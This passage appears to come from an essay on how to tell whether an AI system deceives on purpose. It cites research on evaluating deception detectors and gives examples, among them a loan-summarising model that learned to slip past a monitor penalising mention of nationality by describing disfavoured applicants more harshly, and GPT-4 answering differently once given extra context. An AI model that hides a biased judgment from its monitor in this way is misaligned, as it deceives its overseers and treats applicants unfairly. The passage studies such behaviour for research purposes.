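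Such experiments are easier with a model than with a company, because researchers can run the same model again in slightly different circumstances. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) recommends this, but warns that the results can be hard to interpret. It compares the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

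They discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, with a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned to conceal the bias, or training might have given it a habit of harsher wording. A model could learn to write obscure explanations in either way, but only planning would satisfy the purpose form.

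Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get him medical help. In another case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text on making the explosive C-4. It did so, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew its attention to what the text was about.

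An experiment on the water companies could go wrong in the same way. A regulator could give each company a finished table, confirm that it is legally equivalent to the letter, and offer to pay for the printing. A company that still sent the letter could no longer blame haste, expense or ignorance, and fear of liability would be a weak excuse. But the scheming company would notice the regulator's interest and might well send the table, as the other two would.
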